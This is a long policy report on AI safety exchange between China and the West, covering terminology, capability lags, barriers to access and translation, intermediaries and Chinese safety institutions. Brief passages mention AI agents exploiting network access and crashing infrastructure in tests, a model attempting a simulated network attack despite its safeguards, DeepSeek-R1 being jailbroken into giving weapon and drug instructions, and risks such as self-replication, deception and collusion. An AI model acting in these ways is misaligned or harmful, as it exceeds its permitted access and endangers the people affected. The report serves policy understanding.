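# Engaging China on AI safety research: barriers to exchange, channels for dialogue and the World AI Conference

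## What exchange on AI safety means, and why it is sought across a rivalry

Exchange on AI safety is the contact through which researchers, companies and officials in different countries learn from one another how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Between China and the West, it ranges from laboratories reading each other's published papers to agreements between presidents. The United States and China, the two leading powers in AI, are rivals, and Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China to stay ahead. Yet American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). The two governments have cooperated much less.

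AI safety is research and practice that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. For example, developers train chatbots to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, was a frontier model in April 2026. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is open-weight. Mythos Preview is closed, meaning that users can access it only through interfaces that Anthropic controls.

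A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how many steps a model completes in a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This would be the case if a model copied itself to outside servers and kept running after its developer had tried to shut it down.

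### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", and it also covers public order and the control of information. Suppose a Chinese document contains the sentence "Providers shall assess the *anquan* of an AI service before release." If an internet regulator wrote it, providers probably have to check that the service produces no politically forbidden text. In a cybersecurity standard, they would have to check that attackers cannot steal data through the service or take it over. In a paper from a laboratory that studies runaway systems, they would have to assess whether people can still stop the model. An English translator has to choose "safety" or "security", and neither word shows which of these meanings the writer intended.

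Chinese regulators are least likely to mean preventing runaway systems when they talk about AI safety. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) draws on conversations around the World AI Conference, held annually in Shanghai. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and information control. Loss of control was largely absent from company laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Graylin expects proposals built around loss of control to make no progress with the authorities. He sees better prospects for work to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. His account is a well-placed visitor's impression, based on unnamed contacts, rather than a survey.

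The Chinese word for "controllable" (可控) is just as broad. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, notes that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (失控) is narrower. Xi used it in his speech at the conference in July 2026, which was, by her account, his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. She still finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about the same failures as the international safety community. Foreign readers have to look at the harms a Chinese text describes to know what it is about, because a reader who only counted uses of *anquan* would see far more common ground than exists.

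### Four things that engagement can mean

Reading each other's published work is the least demanding kind of engagement. It requires translation and someone to look for the work, but no consent from the other side, and it reveals only what the writers chose to make public.

Meeting demands more of participants than publishing does, because people say things in a room that they would not print. Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, like the dialogue on AI that the American and Chinese governments held in Geneva in May 2024. Track 2 talks are between private experts only, such as professors and company scientists, who can speculate freely because they commit no government. Track 1.5 talks include both groups, so officials can hear and try out ideas that are not yet anyone's policy.

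Working together, which Bucknall and colleagues call collaboration, means a joint activity with a shared goal. For example, in July 2026 two allied bodies, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Americans and Chinese have mostly worked together by co-writing papers. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety authors since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American safety research has no foreign co-author.

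Agreeing on rules is the most demanding form of exchange, if the rules change what somebody does. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Many joint texts require far less. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement in Seoul that reaffirmed a shared intent to develop AI for good. Bucknall and colleagues class it as mere coordination, in which each party pursues a common goal on its own. Such a statement demands less of its signatories than a joint experiment would. Real rules do not require friendship either. Graylin points to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded while expecting to remain adversaries.

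### Why rivals seek exchange

Harm from AI can cross borders. A criminal in one country can use a model from another to attack a hospital in a third, and a system that has escaped its developer's control could spread over networks anywhere. The first reason Bucknall and colleagues give for why rivals cooperate on strategic technology is that some risks are more than any one of them can manage alone.

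A country can sometimes benefit from sharing a safety measure with its rival. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. An accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues see a possible parallel in AI. If a country had a technique that reliably kept an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval, it could gain by letting its rival use it, as long as the technique revealed no commercial or military secrets.

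A precaution that only one side takes protects little if the other side's models are nearly as capable. If every American company blocked the use of its models for hacking, an attacker would turn to the next best model, and if that one were open-weight, nobody could block him. AISI explains that monitoring and user bans work only while the developer controls access, that anyone who holds the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse, and that no one can recall the copies. The American safeguard then delays the attacker for roughly as long as the other side needs to catch up. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts that delay at about six months for whatever worries people about the most powerful American systems.

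Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that democracies acting alone can slow their AI development only by as much as their companies lead China's.

### How far apart the leading models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score for general capability. By that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in December 2025, scored 144.6, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released that April. The error ranges of those two scores overlap, so the lag between any one pair of models is a rough estimate and the average is more reliable.

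AISI compares models only on hacking skill. In July 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models, both Chinese, performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, it had found a gap of six to ten months. The four-month figure comes from GLM-5.2's results on 70 narrow tasks. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack by itself. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

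The estimated lag depends a good deal on what an institute tests. AISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, five months behind on the narrow tasks. CAISI tested the same model on a broader suite in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Epoch AI's figure, an average lag of four months since January 2026, compares open-weight with closed models regardless of country, so it does not measure China's lag behind the United States.

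AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. The first evidence suggests that they had not done so by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got to step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes ran only a small set of tests and do not give the lag in months. Still, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, so a model well behind the frontier can still be able to break into a small, poorly defended company.

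When the leading models score close together on a test, one can be half a year behind another and only a few per cent worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the remaining difference as 2.7%. This is a difference in scores at one moment, whereas how long a precaution holds depends on the lag in months.

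The lag may also be longer than the release dates suggest, because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months. To account for this, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months, its author's personal estimate, to Epoch's seven. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models take effect. Either way, a safeguard that only American companies adopt gains months of time, probably less than a year.

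### Why rivals hold back

A lead of months is also easy to lose, and exchanges about safety can spread capability as well as precautions. Some safety techniques also make models better products. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Joint work on such a method could advance frontier AI as a whole, or it could help the weaker party more than the stronger. Amodei wants the democracies' lead kept "as large as possible", but when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

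There is some evidence of how much China's laboratories gain from American work. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies recover half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That is a serious transfer, but it happens through access to commercial products. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies also gain from published research, gossip and stolen secrets. No one has estimated how much they learn at safety workshops.

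Exchange could also reveal sensitive information. Evaluators who test whether a model can help build a biological or nuclear weapon need to know what a weapon-builder would need to know, and a government will not want to show a rival their test questions. Joint projects also give a hostile participant the chance to hide a backdoor in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues argue that these dangers vary with the topic, so each piece of research can be assessed separately for whether it is safe to share.

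Legitimacy is harder to test for. Graylin describes sceptics who fear that talks about "safety" with a government that uses the word to mean control of information will make censorship look respectable, and that new bodies based in China will spread Chinese standards under a multilateral name. He thinks they are right about Beijing's motives but wrong about the consequences, because a shared vocabulary for incidents or a jointly recognised set of tests would give each side a way to check the other.

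There is also reluctance on the Chinese side. The people Graylin met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Some also argued that if Washington cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, since companies short of it are more likely to cut corners on testing. In July 2026, as Graylin notes, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on its own advanced models. Arcesati cannot tell whether Beijing is considering them because it fears runaway systems or because it fears leaking know-how to foreigners.

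## Why Western researchers see some Chinese AI research and miss the rest

People outside China can find Chinese scientists' English technical papers on AI safety within minutes. It is much harder to learn how a regulator decided which risks mattered, what a company found when it tested its own model, or what engineers argued about on a standards committee. Chinese officials and engineers mostly write about these things in Chinese, if they write about them publicly at all. Outsiders therefore judge Chinese safety work by the English papers, which are not typical of the rest.

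### Where Chinese authors publish

Chinese computer scientists who find better ways to make models refuse dangerous requests have good reason to write in English. The leading machine-learning conferences use English, as do nearly all papers on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post their work before peer review. Anyone can read these arXiv papers for free on the day they appear.

Chinese standards engineers write for a domestic audience. TC260, the national committee that drafts China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards, has a working group on AI safety that met in Shanghai in May 2026 to discuss 16 proposed national standards. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended, according to *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) by the consultancy Trivium China. The rest of that account is available only to paying subscribers.

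Senior officials also explain their thinking in Chinese journals. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named six main risks from AI in an article in the journal *China Cybersecurity* and put the security of the regime first. Bulgarian readers learned of his reasoning at third hand, through Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), which drew on *Newsweek*.

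Companies publish least about their own safety tests. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It searched model cards (fact sheets published with a model), release notes and technical reports for a specific safety result on a named model, such as how often it produced harmful text or how well it withstood jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its training to refuse. General statements that a model had undergone safety training did not count. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that 31 releases had such a result, only nine of them at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

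The 3.6% measures what an outsider can check, which may be far less than what the companies do. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) notes SemiAnalysis's warning that a missing result does not prove a missing test. The method also lowers the percentage. When a company tested its main model and released it in several sizes, the researchers did not apply the result to the other sizes, and 116 of the 857 releases were research models rather than products. SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American developers, so its count cannot show how far Chinese companies fall short of American ones.

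Serious accidents could stay hidden too. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), explains that since 2025 Chinese rules have required organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. American federal law does not generally require public disclosure either. Colville also reports that the Chinese company Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities found by its model GLM-5.3. The list later disappeared from the company's website, where Z.ai now promises to publish future findings through state databases.

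The remaining source is the laboratories' technical papers, which Colville searched for signs of trouble. Some described AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, exploiting network access that their test environments allowed and sometimes crashing internal infrastructure. None described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment, but an outsider cannot tell whether this has never happened or nobody has published it.

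Researchers can learn more about who is building what from the government's registry of AI services. Companies must file public-facing generative models before launch, and Qian analysed more than 6,000 of these records, up to November 2025, in *China's AI Landscape*. But the registry lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single entry, and it leaves out systems that companies use only internally. Safety researchers can't use it to find out whether a new version of a model behaves worse than the last one.

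### What a reader abroad can open

Western researchers who read Chinese can still lack access to Chinese research. China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic database, holds an estimated 90% or more of the scholarly publications that appear in China, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). On 1 April 2023, CNKI cut off foreign users from part of its collection. The Society for Chinese Studies Librarians' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023) attributes the cut to new requirements from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. In CDL's *Select CNKI resources undergo temporary suspension* (2023), the University of California's digital library told users that CNKI was undergoing an audit of mainly dissertations, conference proceedings,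 patents and statistics under China's rules on sending data abroad.

The cut was narrower than the first headlines suggested, and much of it was temporary. South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily* reported that CNKI's main journals database, which carries almost every Chinese academic journal, stayed open. By April 2024 CNKI had restored dissertations, conference proceedings and Chinese standards, according to the *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023), which CNKI's foreign distributor, East View, keeps up to date. Patents were still closed then, as was CNKI's citation database, which a foreigner would need in order to see which Chinese papers other Chinese authors rely on.

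The closures probably had a modest effect on access to technical safety research, because much of it appears in English outside CNKI. They did more harm to people who study standards and policy, who lost a year of easy access to material that has no English version.

Government websites are harder to reach. For *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) tried to open all 13,508 websites on China's official list of government sites in November 2025, using home internet connections in 14 places, including Shanghai for comparison. Each site got three attempts of 15 seconds. From Shanghai, 91.3% opened normally. About two-thirds did from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and fewer than half did from everywhere else, with a low of 46.7% from the Netherlands.

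Most of these failures do not look deliberate. Only about 10% of the sites clearly blocked foreign visitors, while around 40% of attempts from abroad timed out. When Brussee traced one of these requests, it entered China quickly and then passed between Chinese routers until it expired, which suggests poor network connections. But the deliberate blocks cover important institutions. Anhui, a province of more than 60 million people, has consistently blocked foreign addresses since October 2022, and the Supreme People's Court has blocked them from its Chinese-language site since September 2023.

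Brussee found no sign of a central plan to block foreign visitors. Beijing grades local officials on whether their websites leak secrets or provoke public anger, and it does not check whether foreigners can open them. An official who blocks foreign visitors therefore lowers his risk without hurting his career. Chinese authorities have also worried for years that foreign analysts could combine harmless documents into something sensitive. Brussee calls his evidence for these motives circumstantial, but the blocks keep foreign researchers out whatever the motive.

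### What translation changes

A Chinese text that reaches Western researchers still has to be translated into English. The best-known difficulty is that *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security". TC260 calls its main document on the subject the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but CADE's summary, *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025), translates the same title with "security". A person searching for Chinese work on AI "safety" could miss that page, and a person who found it might think the framework was about hacking. The summary also contains the stray words "ChatGPT said:", apparently because someone pasted in a chatbot's answer without proofreading it.

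Slogans cause subtler mistakes. The *Wall Street Journal* and other newspapers reported that Xi Jinping had endorsed open-source AI models in his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* notes that Xi had used a fixed four-character phrase, "open source and openness" (开源开放), which goes back to a 2017 official AI policy and seems to refer to sharing in a broad sense. The difference matters for predicting whether China will keep releasing its most capable models for download.

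Western readers can misunderstand even an accurate translation if they assume that its terms mean what they would in a Western document. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies issued an AI safety pledge in Chinese and English. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, describes the Western reception of the pledge as "imagined convergence". It quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Some Chinese scientists clearly do, but readers cannot tell from the English version whether the companies that signed meant the same thing by *anquan*, the word translated as "safety".

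### Which work gets attention

Chinese models themselves are highly visible abroad. Foreign engineers work with them every day, and the press covers each major release. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, compared with 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on the site (existing models adapted by further training) were based on Chinese models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports these figures from a Stanford analysis.

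Chinese safety work attracts less attention, even when it is public. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), their counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, at an international summit in France. Hardly anyone abroad followed up on the launch. Four months later, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) wrote in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that little had been publicly reported about CnAISDA, and offered the first comprehensive analysis of it.

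Readers can also overlook important results in documents that many people have opened. DeepSeek's technical papers report that users can jailbreak its model up to three times as often as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes this figure as "buried". DeepSeek claimed to have fixed the weakness with an additional control system.

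Loud public statements, by contrast, get more weight than they deserve. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development at the frontier, *China Daily* dismissed this as self-serving. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at Trivium, argues in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that people who consider only this reaction miss how much AI regulation Beijing is already preparing. Qian sees a similar habit in Washington, where anxious people seize on evidence that China is winning and mistake stated ambitions for achievements, or treat single examples as representative.

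### What the counts leave out

The best-known measure of joint work has the same gap, because it includes only papers with an American author, and few of those are likely to be in Chinese. Bucknall and colleagues calculated the percentage of American researchers' AI safety papers that had co-authors from each foreign country each year. China overtook Britain on this measure in 2017. A paper with Chinese and British co-authors counts once for each country, so the national shares can overlap. The researchers left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so the series stops before most of the recent growth in safety research and cannot show whether political tension has since reduced joint work.

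Most people rely on Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and reports on it in English, for an overview of Chinese research. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the preceding six months and identified 11 key research groups behind a substantial share of them. The papers covered topics such as making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking". Those figures are now more than two years old, and Concordia released a new edition with an interactive website in July 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* uses more recent data from Concordia's database to attribute roughly one paper in ten to Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory.

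Any count of frontier safety papers depends on how its compilers define frontier safety, and most of what a Chinese regulator means by *anquan* falls outside that term. The totals also leave out standards drafts, ministers' essays and companies' internal tests, because these are not technical papers. A growing number of papers shows that more Chinese scientists are working on frontier safety, but it gives little evidence of what officials intend or what companies do before a launch.

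Statisticians call this a selection effect, meaning that the cases an observer sees differ from the rest because of how they reached the observer. It leads to opposite mistakes depending on where the observer looks. Someone who searches for company safety reports will find them for a few per cent of releases and may conclude that Chinese developers hardly test their models. Papers published in English include experiments on self-copying agents and deceptive models, so a reader who relies on them may conclude that China shares the worries of Western laboratories.

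Chinese policy documents often give frontier AI risks less weight than an outsider who knew only the technical literature would expect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a safety report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control over highly advanced AI, but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because the think tank considered it unlikely in the near term. *AI Safety in China #23*, also from Concordia AI, describes a standards body's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, which mentioned frontier risks only briefly.

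This helps explain why well-informed people contradict one another. A ChinaTalk essayist keeps hearing both that China is inherently less concerned about AI risk and that it has now embraced safety, and grants that there is evidence for each claim. In 2025, *Nature* published an opinion article that presented China as the world's leader in AI governance. China Media Project staff replied in Lingua Sinica that they had easily got DeepSeek-R1 to explain how to make anthrax and fentanyl. The article was about rules and the reply was about how a product behaved, so both could be accurate.

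### Who selects and translates

Few people who work on AI safety in the West can follow Chinese sources themselves, so a handful of newsletters and translation projects shape what they know. The stated reason for China AI Bulletin, a recent addition published every two weeks, is that people discussing international coordination often have an incomplete or outdated picture of China.

The most specialised of them is Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In autumn 2026 its writers, mainly Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad, produced an issue roughly every two weeks on regulation, standards and technical papers. They select material relevant to severe risks, which is what their readers want. But a subscriber sees the few paragraphs on loss of control and none of the many Chinese pages on other subjects, and can easily forget how small a share those paragraphs are. Concordia also tests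 Chinese models for dangerous capabilities and hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference, so its staff know the people they write about and have reason to stay on good terms with them. Concordia is also small. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) came out late and covered three months at once because the staff had been busy with the summit in France and other projects.

Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI. Because *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security", he translates it as "safety/security", as in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The newsletter is free, and readers who can afford it pay voluntarily. Readers also vote on what he translates next. They chose a government think tank's announcement about safety tests, which he covered in *CAICT launches 2026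 AI Safety Evaluations*. Reader funding and voting keep him independent of any institution's agenda, but readers may never vote for a standard that is important but dull.

DigiChina, a project that began at the think tank New America and later moved to Stanford University, mainly translates official texts such as laws, regulations and speeches. It often adds comments from several specialists, who do not always agree. It therefore covers state policy statements better than the work of laboratories. ChinaTalk, an American newsletter and podcast, tends to focus on current debates in Washington and publishes many pieces by outside contributors. Qian, for example, worked at the Oxford China Policy Lab when she analysed the registry and later moved to GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance. Such essays select facts to support an argument, and readers who want the underlying documents have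 to find them themselves.

Geopolitechs explains how Chinese regulators work, often in more detail than newspapers do. Its article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described how the CAC had arranged the first version of TC260's framework in 2024 as a "toolbox" rather than a new law. The article also predicted that the international AI organisation China was then planning would in effect replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That organisation became WAICO, an intergovernmental body with 29 founding signatories rather than a national counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Intermediaries such as Geopolitechs have to guess what Chinese institutions are for, and their guesses can circulate long after they are out of date.

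Intermediaries who agree may also be drawing on the same source, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The warnings from ASPI and the China Media Project support each other, but Colville covered Chinese AI for the China Media Project for two years before he moved to ASPI. Several newsletters that give the same reading of a speech may all rely on the same translation.

### One framework, from Jinan to an English news report

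TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week in Jinan. The 130-page file contains the Chinese text in its first 48 pages and an official English translation in the rest, so in this case foreign readers did not have to wait for one.

The official English translation is usable but careless. The Chinese adjective *yansheng* (衍生) describes risks that follow indirectly from the use of AI. The translators translate it as "secondary" in the chapter that lists these risks and "derivative" in the chapter on how to counter them. An English reader who searched for "secondary" would therefore miss the countermeasures.

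Most people encountered the document through a much shorter notice, which the CAC posted on its account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reprinted the notice that evening. In three short paragraphs, the notice names the bodies that drafted the framework and describes the changes in one general sentence, which says that the drafters had updated the classification of risks and refined the technical and governance measures. It gives no examples of risks.

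The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun mentioned the framework while answering questions about American warnings. ETV Bharat carried the Press Trust of India's report of his remarks as *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Its one sentence on the framework's content is very close to the one in the Chinese notice, with a small difference. According to the notice, TC260 had refined its own list of measures, but in the English report the framework "sets out recommendations on optimising technological safeguards", which sounds like advice to somebody else.

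That report does not mention that TC260 is a standards committee or that the framework is not a law, which readers need to know to judge the framework's weight. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained that the previous version was not binding but could preview later technical standards and perhaps regulations. SemiAnalysis notes that version 3.0 also imposes no mandatory duties tied to a model's capabilities.

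The reader would also miss the preface's statement that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace. The preface calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of AI could exceed human foresight and control. A few lines later, the principles make promoting innovation "the first priority" (第一要务). Quoting only one of these passages would make TC260 seem concerned mainly with safety or mainly with industrial growth.

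Longer accounts emphasised different points. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) put AI agents in the headline. The Indian Express's article focused on models that deceive evaluators and conceal their abilities, concerns its readers would recognise from American debates. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a close reading for Koreans, highlighted threats to the state's ideological security. It also cited a clause that classes supply disruptions from other countries' export controls as an inherent risk of AI, and an appendix that includes a right not to be forced to take sides. An American negotiator would surely want to know that the Chinese list of AI safety risks includes American policy, but neither the Indian news report nor the Indian Express's article mentions it.

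Concordia published its issue on the framework on 23 September, nine days after the release and shortly before Xi met President Trump. That is fast for a small staff doing a careful reading, but most newspaper readers had moved on by then.

Copies of earlier versions may be incomplete. AGORA, an American online archive of AI policy documents, holds a plain-text copy of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, with a warning that footnotes and tables may be missing. The framework sorts risks and matches them with countermeasures, so a missing table could remove much of its substance.

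### What Chinese researchers can see of Western work

Chinese researchers face less of a language barrier than Western researchers do, but their internet access is more restricted. Brussee cites a count of at least 311,000 foreign domains blocked by the Great Firewall, the state's internet filtering system. A research team that tracked its blocking of websites for 20 months, in work published by USENIX, describes filters that keep adapting to attempts to get around them. Access may also depend on where in China someone lives. In August 2023, people in Henan province began to report that they could not open sites that worked elsewhere in the country, which led Wu and Zohaib to look for provincial filters in seven provinces and municipalities. The United States also blocks users in mainland China and Hong Kong from a range of government and military websites.

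Still, Chinese scientists who publish in English can also read the main Western safety texts, which are publicly available in English. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, so a researcher in Beijing who can reach those pages has more company test results to read from America than from China. More than 100 experts released the International AI Safety Report in February 2026, and within the month two research assistants at Fudan University in Shanghai, Liu and Yuan (2026), published a summary in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*. Colville has also noticed Communist Party officials studying foreign theories of catastrophic AI risk.

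Readers in China who depend on newspapers also see only part of the Western debate. Within about a day of Amodei's call for slower AI development, the nationalist tabloid *Global Times* responded that the proposal looked reasonable at first glance but had a hidden agenda against China's AI industry. Amodei's wish to preserve the democracies' lead gave the suspicion some basis, but the tabloid's readers would have learned little about the risks that prompted him to write.

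## Who does AI safety work in China, and how far it goes

China has no single counterpart to Britain's AISI. A state-backed laboratory, academic institutes in Beijing, a ministry's think tank and a standards committee each do part of the work, so a foreign institute must choose its partner by topic. In the report by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis recalls that foreign observers kept asking where China's AI safety institute was. He now thinks this may have been the wrong question, because Beijing often splits responsibility for a strategic technology among overlapping bodies, as it has with semiconductors and biotechnology.

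### Shanghai builds the tests, Beijing defines the risks

Shanghai AI Lab is probably the most capable partner for experiments. It trains its own large models, so its engineers know from experience how safety training affects a model's other abilities and how test questions can leak into training data and inflate scores. Its OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of benchmarks, or standard tests, on open and proprietary models, which lets researchers compare one generation of models with the next.

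In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, AI research that runs outside human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. A model that crosses the "yellow line", an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses the "red line", its developer should suspend development or deployment. A model below both lines needs only routine monitoring.

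In the first round of tests, the researchers found that no recent frontier model had crossed a red line. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) points out that the researchers used Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, so British evaluators would find their methods familiar. The laboratory's safety group, AI45Lab, has since released an incremental update, F1.5.

But the laboratory drew these lines itself, and it is hardly neutral. Triolo notes that it develops frontier models, receives government support, does business and may evaluate its competitors. He found little public evidence that it can demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically influence regulatory approval. Like anyone else, it can download an open-weight model on the day of release, but by then a warning comes too late to stop the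 weights from spreading.

Researchers in Beijing work more on deciding which risks to test for. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance develops international standards for evaluation and ways to grade the maturity of an organisation's safety practices. Xue Lan, a scholar at the university, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, so the institute's ideas can reach the government without passing through a regulator.

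Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Its ForesightSafety Bench extends to autonomous agents, robots, AI used in scientific research and risks to human existence. Both Beijing institutes do research and give advice, and neither is known to have the power to make companies give it access to their models.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, launched a safety benchmark in 2024 that covered harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. In February 2026 it added tests for agents, for particular industries such as energy and finance, and for "frontier safety", which includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes this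 as the most comprehensive revision so far. CAICT usually publishes its results without naming the models, so a foreign institute can learn how Chinese products perform as a group but not which one has a problem.

CnAISDA, the body set up to talk to foreigners, has the fewest resources. In 2025, AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Its Chinese name means "network" rather than "association", which is more accurate because it links Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number.

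CnAISDA's leaders are more influential than its budget would suggest. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is its main public spokesperson, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, gives it scientific credibility. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, has confirmed that the government backs it. CnAISDA can introduce a foreign institute to the right people, but according to AI Frontiers, it was not equipped to evaluate models itself.

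Companies can decline to work with any of these bodies, but they cannot avoid the CAC, the internet regulator that registers their models. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters article in The Standard. Much of the skill needed to judge a frontier model is in laboratories that, unlike the CAC, cannot hold up a product.

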